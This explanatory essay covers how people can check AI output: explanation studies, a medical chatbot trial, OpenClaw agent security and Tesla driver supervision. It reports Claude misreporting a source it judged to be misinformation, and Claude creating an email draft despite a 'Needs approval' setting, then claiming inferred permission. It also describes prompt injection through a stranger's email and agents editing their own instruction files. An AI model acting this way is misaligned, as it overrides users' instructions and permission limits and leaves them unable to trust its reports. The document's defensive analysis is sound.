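In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula better predicted the model's output. But people who saw the inner workings of either model corrected the inflated price less than those with a black box, and so made worse estimates. The second experiment reduced the prices to typical American levels, in case New York prices had confused people, and gave the same result.

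In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, corrections were again smaller among participants who could see the formula, but the two groups did about equally well when warned.

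Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, participants had also just guessed what the model would predict. Those who could see the formula guessed more accurately, so they may have had too high a price in mind.

The finding has limits. On ordinary apartments, people with any of the models made better estimates than people without one, and would have done better still by accepting the model's price. The experiments also covered only one task and one kind of model. Reasoning in plain English may be easier to follow than a formula, but it can run to thousands of words, and these experiments do not show which difference matters more. The researchers had used the formula to work out where the model would fail, so visibility clearly helps a specialist who has time to look for weaknesses, whereas the participants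 were busy estimating prices.

More recently, Gema and colleagues asked two language models to detect when another model had tailored an answer to a user's preference. Access to that model's reasoning helped the older of the two, GPT-4o-mini, wherever the preference came from. It gave GPT-5.6 Luna a detectable advantage only when the preference was in the user's message. These results are weak evidence of how people would do, but they suggest that even a reader that doesn't get tired gains least from the reasoning when the influence comes from outside the user's message.

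The third and fourth experiments also suggest that users would do better to write down their own rough answer before opening the model's explanation, and to look for anything unusual about their case. A provider could warn users when a request looks unlike those the model handles well, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose, but it would first need a reliable way to recognise such requests.

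### Spotting a misread request

Reasoning text can be useful even when it is incomplete. Suppose a woman in Britain asks a chatbot on 20 April, "I bought a coat on 3/4 and the shop allows returns for 30 days. Can I still take it back?" The chatbot replies that the return period has ended. This sounds plausible, so she might give up on the refund.

If the displayed reasoning includes "bought on March 4, so the last day for returns was April 3", she can see the mistake at once. She meant 3 April, so she has until 3 May. She doesn't need to understand language models to notice this, because she knows when she bought the coat. She can write the date in words and ask again. If the answer changes, the date was probably the problem, and she can confirm the new answer by counting the days herself.

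The same applies when a model does a different task from the one it was given. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes cases in which Claude was supposed to report faithfully what a source said, but argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then misreported it. An outside monitor who doesn't know the original instruction may find this reasoning responsible, but the person who asked for an accurate report knows that Claude has done something else.

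Users are therefore best at finding mistakes about things they know themselves, such as dates, their circumstances and what they wanted. If the reasoning had given the correct purchase date but relied on an outdated returns policy, the woman would have had to look up the shop's current policy to find the mistake.

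## The Oxford trial of medical advice: what users put in

The woman who bought the coat could correct the chatbot because she knew the purchase date. Someone asking about an illness also knows things the model doesn't, but may not know which of them matter. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people ask ChatGPT more than 40 million health questions every day.

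In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well such conversations work. They gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of an illness and asked them to decide what to do, some with a language model's help and some without.

### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and the common cold. Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, including details unrelated to the illness. The doctors revised the texts until they agreed on the right level of care, which could be self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors then read the scenarios and listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

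The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024.

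Each participant chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. The level of care had to match the doctors' answer exactly, but only one of the named conditions had to be on the doctors' list. Wrong guesses were not penalized, yet participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

### The models alone and with users

The researchers also gave the complete scenarios to the models and asked them the same two questions, 60 times per scenario. The table compares the models' results with the participants'. The control group's figure for conditions comes from Science News.

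| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Over 40% | No significant difference from people using a model |

People who used a model were worse at naming a relevant condition than people who did not. The control group's odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

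Better descriptions could not have solved the whole problem, because even when given every fact, the models chose the right level of care only 56.3 per cent of the time on average. Danielle Bitterman, who studies patients' use of AI at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, suggests a reason in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an article reprinted from The New York Times. She says models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports and get much less of the experience that teaches doctors to make such decisions.

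### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions to find out where correct suggestions were lost. The models mentioned at least one relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, compared with 95 per cent when given the full scenario. But fewer than 34.5 per cent of participants' final answers included one. People therefore lost more correct suggestions after the model replied than through how they described the case.

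The questions people asked may also explain some of the first loss. The researchers had asked the models for all relevant conditions, but several participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?"

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, so participants did little better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions. One participant trusted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

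The researchers then read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. The Star describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but left out details such as where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the scenario was about gallstones.

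The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, they started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. In two others, they focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some users noticed such mistakes and redirected the conversation.

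### Two descriptions of one headache

One scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke in which blood spreads around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o about it in similar words and got opposite advice. The table summarises their messages, which The Star quotes in full.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | "Terrible headache" | "Worst headache ever" |
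| Onset | Not mentioned | Sudden, mentioned twice |
| Stiff neck | Yes | Yes |
| Pain or trouble with light | Yes | Yes |
| Question | None | What action to take |
| GPT-4o's advice | Rest in a dark room, drink water, consider a painkiller | Go to an emergency department or call emergency services |

Bean and colleagues present this as a case of a model giving inconsistent answers to similar messages. In *Medical chatbots* (2026), Thomas Lumley, a professor of biostatistics in Auckland, puts more weight on what the first user left out. That user never mentioned the sudden onset, which Lumley points out is a sign of something very serious.

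Two conversations are not enough to show whether the missing detail changed the advice, because the first user might have got different advice by sending the same message again. A researcher would have to send both messages many times to measure how much the detail mattered. But a stiff neck is also a warning sign, as Lumley notes, so even the first message gave GPT-4o a good reason to ask how the headache had started.

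### Typing errors and tone

Unlike a missing symptom, typing errors and an anxious tone shouldn't change the facts of a case, but they can still change a model's advice. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested this with 208 patient questions, 61 about cancer and 147 from a medical forum on Reddit. They made nine altered versions of each question and gave them to GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a specialised medical model. For each reply, they recorded whether the model told the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

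To allow for chance variation, the researchers repeated the original questions and subtracted the changes that occurred anyway. The table shows the remaining increases, in percentage points, for advice on managing at home. The last column covers only cases with clinicians' answers.

| Alteration | Advice changed in either direction | Changed from seeking care to managing at home | Changed to managing at home when clinicians advised care |
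|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Average of all nine | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

Typing errors made the advice less stable but did not clearly push it towards staying at home. In the paper, changes in either direction ranged from 7 to 9 per cent, and the change towards managing at home averaged under 5 points. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported the 7 to 9 per cent range as an increase in the share of self-management advice.

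Colourful wording, such as dramatic expressions, had the largest effect. This result is harder to interpret because a small language model rewrote the messages, which also made them longer. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which compares how clinicians and models respond to similar alterations, warns that such alterations may accidentally hide or play down clinical information. The small model that rewrote the messages also classified the advice, although the researchers checked its classifications by hand.

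In a separate test with 1,333 exam-style cases, seven of the alterations each lowered the models' diagnostic accuracy by about 5 to 9 points. Accuracy fell by about the same amount whether a model received the case as a single description or in a conversation.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior author, told MIT News that in follow-up work the models were sensitive to changes that did not affect clinicians. But *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) notes that language models handle slang and typing errors better than earlier software did, though irrelevant details can still cause errors. A user who corrects her spelling therefore removes one source of variation, but she probably gains more by checking that she has included the important symptoms.

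### Instructions given piecemeal

Adam Mahdi, the senior author of the Oxford trial, told Science News that people tend to give information slowly instead of all at once. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues measured how this affects a model's answers in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and split each one into pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models.

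One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the piecemeal version, the detail about melting can come last. A model that answers before then will probably calculate three hours and must later replace that answer.

Models scored an average of 39 per cent lower when the pieces of an instruction were spread over several turns than when they received the complete instruction. When they received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. The drop came from spreading the pieces over several turns, and even two turns were enough to cause it.

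The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and defined unreliability as

*U* = *P*₉₀ − *P*₁₀,

where *P*₉₀ and *P*₁₀ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores. *U* more than doubled in piecemeal conversations, to about 50 points on a scale of 100, whereas *P*₉₀ fell by only 16 per cent. The models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely too much on their earlier answers. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had the same problem.

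Repeating the facts helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received one piece per turn, and 76.6 when the simulated user restated everything in a final message. It scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces together at the start of a new conversation. The earlier, mistaken turns seem to lower its score even after it has every fact.

None of these tasks involved medical advice, and the simulated users always supplied all the necessary information in the end. Laban and colleagues think real conversations are probably worse. The Oxford trial gives another reason for caution about their figures. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people did. They also did well on different scenarios from those on which real people did well.

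### Newer models and real patients

The Oxford trial used models from 2024, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. An OpenAI spokesperson cited internal data and said the company's current models were significantly better at answering health questions. Bean and colleagues also expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but are unsure whether people who use these models will make better decisions.

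Studies of newer models show progress but also some of the same dangers. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* compared answers based only on a back-pain patient's main complaint with those based on structured clinical details. The details generally improved performance, especially the accuracy of the first diagnosis, but both models often missed serious conditions that needed prompt attention.

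In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the best and most consistent answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems. But all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Both studies gave the models prepared text, so they provide little evidence of how well patients would describe their own symptoms or use the replies.

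The Oxford participants were not ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network for research on medical AI, told The New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Patients can feel where it hurts and have a strong reason to answer carefully, but they may also be frightened or in too much pain to write clearly. The participants earned £2.25 each and risked nothing by choosing the wrong care. The researchers also accessed the models through APIs, and the same models might have behaved differently in a commercial app with its own system prompt.

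The trial is therefore good evidence that a model's medical knowledge does not automatically reach the person using it. The results cannot be used to estimate how often a chatbot of late 2026 will mislead a sick person.

### Who should find the missing facts

The Star says that about half of the mistakes in the trial "appeared to be the result of user error". This is partly fair. Only the patient can report her symptoms, and the participants had received all the facts they needed. One of them seems to have withheld information to test the model's suggestions. The models' results with the full scenarios also suggest that a better description from the participant would often have produced a better answer.

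Participants often did not know what information the models needed, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, told The New York Times that users should not necessarily have to write the perfect question. He thinks chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do. Lumley says that doctors, lawyers and plumbers all have to learn what to ask people who don't share their expertise, and he sees no reason in principle why software could not learn this too.

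Bean and Lumley have the better argument about facts whose importance only a specialist would recognise. The first headache patient could easily have said, if asked, whether the pain came on suddenly, but she had no reason to think of it herself. It is fair to expect users to report accurately what they know and to answer questions honestly. The EU's AI Act gives some professional users a duty over the data they put into high-risk systems, but a patient at home can hardly be expected to question herself as a doctor would.

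However, a chatbot that asks for one fact at a time receives the facts piecemeal, which Laban and colleagues found so damaging. To avoid this, a provider could have its software collect the answers and send them to the model as a single new request. OpenAI gave The New York Times data suggesting that its current models ask follow-up questions about six times as often as the older one did. The figure is encouraging, but it does not show whether the models ask the right questions or use the answers well.

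### Describing a case well

A fuller message about the headache might read: "I'm 20 and have no medical conditions. At about 11 pm on 3 May I suddenly got the worst headache of my life. My neck is stiff, light hurts my eyes, and my temperature is 37.2 °C. I'm not sure whether I hit my head. What should I do now?" Someone with these symptoms should call an ambulance before writing a message, but this level of detail suits less urgent problems too.

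The advice to put everything in one message has the strongest experimental support. Laban and colleagues tested it directly, though with simulated users and without medical questions. The back-pain study supports giving more clinical detail. According to *How user framing affects medical AI reliability*, models lose the most accuracy when examination findings and test results are missing, so a patient who has these should include them.

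The evidence for restarting is less direct. GPT-4o scored 90.9 in new conversations that began with all the facts. But the researchers did not select conversations that had already gone wrong, and these may involve harder problems on which a second attempt is also more likely to fail. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to summarize everything the user has told it, then starting a new chat with that summary. The user should check the summary first, because it may include the model's own assumptions.

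Neither the Oxford trial nor the experiments on tone and piecemeal instructions tested dates and units separately. The reasons for writing them precisely are practical. Writing the month in words would have prevented the mistake about the coat, and "37.2 °C" gives the model more information than "a bit warm".

Gourabathina and colleagues found that a generally unsure tone changed the advice, but they did not test a specific doubt, such as whether the patient hit her head. It therefore seems sensible to state such a doubt once, next to the fact it concerns. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o became less accurate when a prompt stated an outside opinion assertively, and recommends hedged wording. For example, "My neighbour wondered about migraine" is safer than "It's definitely migraine".

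A user can also ask the model what else it needs to know before it answers, though the Oxford trial did not test this. Even if she describes everything, she still has to judge the reply, perhaps while in pain and with little time to check it. The models often chose the wrong level of care when they had the whole scenario, so reassurance from a chatbot is a poor reason to stay at home with a serious symptom.

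## OpenClaw: updating and limiting an agent on the user's own computer

A patient who asks a hosted chatbot for advice controls little beyond what she tells it. Someone who installs an AI agent on her own computer can also decide which version runs and what it may access, but she has to maintain it herself.

OpenClaw is one of the most popular of these agents. Peter Steinberger launched it in 2025 as Clawdbot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, he renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic requested a change, and then OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. Its code is public and anyone can install it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that by May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, with more than 360,000 stars. Stars work like bookmarks, so they indicate interest, not the number of installations.

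### What runs at home and what runs elsewhere

A user writes to OpenClaw through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), a program on her computer, called the gateway, then gathers her message, the earlier conversation, any add-ons and the tools the agent may use, and calls a language model. If the model's reply requests an action, such as opening a file or running a command, OpenClaw carries it out on her computer.

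The user chooses the model in a configuration file, where she enters the provider, the model's name and an API key, a secret code that lets the provider identify and bill her. She can run an open-weight model on her own machine. If she chooses a hosted model from OpenAI or Anthropic, that company controls the model and receives whatever the agent sends it. She also controls which version of OpenClaw she runs, whether other computers can reach it over the internet, which accounts it can use, and which add-ons and permissions it has.

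These choices matter because, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw on a personal computer can by default reach all the files, passwords and services on the machine. The researchers ran their own agents on remote machines, where a user can grant access to one service at a time, for example by letting the agent read her Google calendar but not change it.

### The flaw fixed in version 2026.1.29

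In January 2026, an OpenClaw user who clicked a malicious link could give a stranger control of her agent. The program's control page could send out an access token, which works much like a password, and anyone who received it could operate the agent. *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) reports a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and dates the fixed version to 30 January, but Techzine dates it to 29 January, which matches the version number.

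Keeping OpenClaw off the public internet did not prevent this attack, so users who had done so still needed the update. According to GitLab's advisory, the flaw also affected installations that accepted connections only from the same computer, because the user's own browser made the connection to the attacker.

She also needed it quickly. *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* (Cheek, 2026) reported that attacks began within 72 hours of the agent becoming widely popular. The attackers used this flaw along with other methods, such as harmful add-ons.

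### How many installations remained vulnerable

The security company SecurityScorecard searched the internet for OpenClaw control pages in February. Its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* says it found more than 40,000 installations in the first 24 hours and flagged 35.4 per cent of those it observed as vulnerable to a remote takeover. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* gives counts of 15,200 vulnerable installations and 42,900 internet addresses, which match this percentage. The figure covers takeover flaws in general, so it only approximates the number of installations that still lacked the January fix.

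On 9 February, about ten days after the fix, SiliconANGLE reported an earlier count from the same research, with 12,812 vulnerable installations, 28,663 addresses and a vulnerable share of 63 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 12,812 is only 45 per cent of those addresses and 32 per cent of the 40,214 installations given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The figure of 35.4 per cent is easier to trust because the published counts support it.

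HEAL Security also reports that 78 per cent of the installations still carried one of the program's two older names. The program was last renamed at about the same time as the fix, so one would expect far more than 35.4 per cent to be vulnerable. Either the name on a control page does not reliably indicate the version, or SecurityScorecard missed many vulnerable installations.

A scan of this kind also misses laptops that outsiders cannot reach, although the January flaw affected those too. Many of the installations it does find are on rented servers (Techzine reports that 45 per cent of those found were on Alibaba's cloud service), so the scan's percentage may not apply to people who run OpenClaw at home.

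The counts also don't show how fast existing users updated. Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard said that the number of exposed systems usually falls after a first scan as people install the fix, but this time it rose because new users kept arriving. Constantinescu (2026) reported in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that the total had passed 135,000 by 12 February.

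Some users may not have known that outsiders could reach their agent. SecurityScorecard found that OpenClaw accepted connections from any network by default, whereas Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes it as designed to run locally. Users have good reason to check this setting.

### Why updates lag

On 26 February, OpenClaw's developers released version 2026.2.25 to fix another serious flaw, which could let a malicious website take over an agent on the visitor's own computer. They did so less than 24 hours after learning of the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026). A user who had installed the January fix and then stopped updating was vulnerable again.

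*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports that researchers filed 470 security advisories (notices of a flaw) against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, more than six a day. Few people will read that many notices about a program that sorts their email, and someone who installed it in December as "Clawdbot" might not have realised that a warning about "OpenClaw" applied to them.

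People also postpone updates because an update can break something that works. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a large redesign of the program that broke many add-ons at once. A user who relied on one of them had to choose between installing the safer version and keeping the add-on.

Security advice can delay updates. OpenClaw users can install it through npm, a public service for distributing software, and attackers sometimes plant harmful code in such services. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* therefore tells people to disable automatic downloads from npm and review each package before applying it. This is sensible for a university with security staff, but a person at home would struggle to review the code and may forget to update once automatic downloads are off.

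Updates can also change the limits that a user has set. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code, which also runs on the user's computer, lists seven dated releases between 30 October and 10 November 2026. The 3 November release added a prompt that appears before certain tool calls send the user's account email address over the network. The 9 November release removed permission prompts for actions by mods, a kind of add-on, even where the user's own rules required them. Rules forbidding an action still applied. A user who updates without reading the changelog might never learn that she had lost those prompts.

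A hosted model can get better or worse without any action by the user, as ChatGPT and Claude users found in 2025. An OpenClaw user with a hosted model must update the agent herself, but the provider may change the model the agent uses.

There is still a strong case for running a current version of an agent that has access to private accounts. Attackers can read public advisories to learn which versions are vulnerable, and a stranger who can operate the computer usually does more damage than an annoying change or a broken add-on. Some users can avoid part of this trade-off by running a long-term support version, which generally receives security fixes with fewer other changes. When the security company Trail of Bits found 24 flaws in OpenClaw, the developers put the fixes into both the newest version, 2026.8.1, and a long-term support version, 2026.7.33, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes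 Security Audit* (2026).

### What an update cannot repair

Updating OpenClaw does not invalidate a password or key that an attacker has already copied. Someone who stole a user's API key could keep sending requests at her expense after she installed the fixed version, because the provider would still accept the key. Hive Pro's *One Click to Compromise* therefore advises users to replace exposed credentials as well as update. The user has to cancel the old key in her account with the provider, create a new one, and do the same for every other service the agent could reach.

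A harmful add-on can also survive an update. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are folders of instructions, sometimes with code, that teach the agent a task. Users can get them from ClawHub, a public marketplace. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign in which twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills, 677 of them from a single account. The skills stole API keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallet data.

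A careful user would have had trouble avoiding the malicious skills because the attackers gave them names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings. The attackers needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

Automatic scanning helps, but it misses some of these skills. *MalSkills* (2026) presents a scanner that flagged 620 skills in seven marketplaces. Two of the researchers examined each one by hand and confirmed 400 as malicious, including 262 previously unreported ones in three marketplaces that already had security checks. The other 220, more than a third, were false alarms, so a user who relied on this scanner alone would have rejected many harmless skills. It is safer to install few skills and remove unused ones. After removing a malicious skill, the user still has to replace any keys it could have copied.

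### Five commercial agents and their permission prompts

Updates fix known faults in the software. Restricting the agent's permissions limits the damage when it misunderstands a request or when an attacker exploits an unfixed flaw.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, most of them from research papers, and tested five commercial agents. It compared how users state their rules, how the software translates these into its own rules, and how it enforces them. The proposals mainly aimed for little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same result every time. None fully achieved all three.

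To test the commercial agents, Michael and Roesner opened new accounts and granted a few permissions, such as access to a Gmail account or a folder. They asked each agent to do something that needed the permission, tried each available setting, and then withdrew access to see whether the agent still had it. The agent that worked in its own remote browser had no permissions for them to grant. The table shows what they found in May and June 2026.

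| Agent | Who approved actions | What the user could not control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Usually the user, sometimes an automatic reviewer without notice | Could not switch off the reviewer without blocking the tool |
| Claude Cowork | The user | Could not withdraw a folder permission from an old session within the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | The user, every time | Could not approve actions in advance |
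| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nobody | Could not set permissions for the remote browser |
| Codex | The user, or an automatic reviewer if she turned it on | Could not turn on the reviewer for some tools only |

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend towards two extremes. Some burden users with frequent prompts. Others usually rely on an automatic reviewer, a language model that decides whether an action is allowed, and users may have little or no control over it.

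In one test, the researchers set Claude to "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but it created a draft without asking. When asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, especially if the user wanted one, but a user would reasonably expect that setting to produce a prompt. The researchers noticed the automatic approval in a browser log that few users would open.

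An automatic reviewer can also be stricter than the user. ChatGPT refused Michael and Roesner's own request to send a test email they had written to look like an attack. They could not inspect the companies' code, and the products have probably changed since. OpenClaw was not one of the five products, so the study cannot show how well its permissions work.

### What a high approval rate can show

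People who see frequent prompts may start approving them with little thought. This approval fatigue is related to automation complacency. Michael and Roesner cite research showing that people overwhelmed by prompts often grant too much access.

A high approval rate alone does not prove that a user has stopped supervising the agent. Imagine two users who each receive 1,000 prompts, ten of them for harmful actions, and who each approve 93 per cent. The first supervises the agent by reading every prompt, and she refuses all ten harmful actions and another 60 that she doesn't want. The second refuses 70 prompts at random, so on average she stops fewer than one of the ten harmful actions.

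Careful users would probably also have a high approval rate, since most of an agent's requests are steps in a task they gave it. To measure fatigue, a company would need to know which requests its users should have refused and how many of those they did refuse. It would also need to measure each type of action separately, because someone may approve nearly every request to read a file but think hard before letting the agent delete one.

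An approval rate shows how often the agent interrupts people for an answer that is almost always yes. A provider could reasonably use it to find prompts to drop for harmless actions, but it would be poor evidence that the remaining prompts protect anybody.

### An email assistant with two levels of access

Suppose a woman asks her agent to summarise her inbox every morning. For this job, the agent only needs to read her mail. She could also let it send and delete messages, so it can answer routine questions and clear out advertisements.

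A stranger's email might contain a line telling the agent to forward the user's latest bank statement to an outside address. The model receives this line as text, together with the user's instructions, and may follow it. This is called prompt injection. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) explains Simon Willison's idea of the "lethal trifecta", which is that an agent is especially dangerous if it can see private data, reads material from outsiders and has a way to send information out. An assistant that can read and send email has all three.

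| What goes wrong | Read-only access | Access to read, send and delete |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands her | She gets a wrong summary, which she can compare with the emails | It may send a wrong reply or delete something she needs |
| A stranger's email contains instructions | The summary may mislead her | It may also forward the bank statement and delete the evidence |
| An attacker takes over the agent | He can read her mail | He can also write to people in her name and delete their replies |

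Read-only access prevents the most direct harm, but the agent could still leak the bank statement if it has another way to send information, such as a web browser or a messaging app. Even with read-only access, if she uses a hosted model, the model's provider receives the text of her emails. An attacker who can read her mail may also find links for resetting her other passwords.

A read-only permission in her email account is a much stronger limit than a rule in OpenClaw's instructions. If she only writes "never delete anything" in the instructions, the model may not follow the rule, and *Agents of Chaos* notes that the agent can edit its own instruction files. With a read-only permission, the email company's server rejects any request to send or delete through that connection, whatever the model writes.

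The agent must also be unable to bypass that permission. If OpenClaw can use a browser in which she is logged in to her email, it may be able to send messages from there. Michael and Roesner saw ChatGPT's agent mode open Gmail through its remote browser without any of the prompts that the chat mode required. Running the agent on a separate computer or under a separate user account makes such workarounds harder. Penligent reports that Microsoft considers OpenClaw unsuitable for an ordinary personal or work computer. Jamieson O'Reilly, the project's security adviser, told Infosecurity Magazine that there was "no perfectly secure set-up".

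The safest arrangement for the morning summary is read-only access, without a browser or any other tool that can send her data to a stranger. If she later wants help with replies, the agent can draft them in its summary and she can copy them into emails herself. This takes a little longer, but she reads each message before sending it. A filter in her email account can move advertisements to a folder, so the agent doesn't need permission to delete them.

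When she no longer needs the agent, she should revoke its access in her email account's settings. Trail of Bits' audit of OpenClaw highlighted that tasks already running must also lose access as soon as the user revokes it. She should therefore stop any running tasks and check that the agent no longer appears in the account's list of connected apps.

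## Tesla driver assistance: watching the output

Tesla tells everyone who uses its driver assistance to supervise the car at all times. That means watching the system's output, which is the car's movement on the road, and catching each mistake as it happens. A read-only permission, by contrast, stops an AI agent from sending an email even when nobody is watching.

Tesla has sold two driver assistance systems. Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets. Both are "Level 2" on the scale of the engineering association SAE, which means that the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must monitor it and take over if necessary.

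### What the driver sees and controls

The driver can see the road, feel the car slow down or drift, and check a screen that shows the vehicles and lanes the software has detected. The car also warns her. She cannot see how the software reaches its decisions or tell when it is about to fail.

Suppose a police car is parked in a driver's lane. If her Tesla keeps its speed, it may be about to brake, or the software may not have recognised the police car as an obstacle. She cannot tell which from the car's motion until it is nearly time to brake. The police car might be missing from the screen, but she would have to look away from the road to notice.

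The driver can choose where to use the system, clean the cameras, install updates, take over and report faults. Choosing where to use it is probably the most effective, since she can switch it off before she reaches fog or roadworks. Cleaning the cameras doesn't help against low sun. Updates can fix some problems. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an inquiry into Tesla's remote parking feature in April 2026, after several updates partly intended to improve the detection of blocked cameras. But that feature had mostly caused minor damage at low speed.

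Taking over the steering can itself cause a crash. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Autopilot resisted a driver who tried to adjust the steering, and Autosteer then switched off. Other companies' systems paused while the driver steered and then resumed. A Tesla's cruise control could maintain the car's speed after Autosteer switched off, and a driver who missed the change would think the car was still steering. In its detailed analysis, NHTSA found 55 crashes in which this appeared to happen. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer.

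Drivers' reports played a small part in the investigation. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) lists 467 relevant crashes, only 12 of which appear in owners' complaints to the regulator. Most of the evidence came from Tesla, crash reports that companies must file, and the media.

### Crashes with time to brake

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes. In an early analysis of 16 crashes involving emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, NHTSA found that, on average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. In the crashes with video, the scene was visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. Drivers therefore had several seconds to act if they watched the road, but almost none if they waited for Autopilot to hand back control.

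The investigation eventually covered 956 reported crashes. NHTSA set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient evidence, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot not being in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Another 111 followed an accidental override of Autosteer, and 145 happened on wet or otherwise slippery roads.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The time was at least five seconds in 59 cases, and more than ten seconds in 19 of those. In 135 incidents with usable data, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

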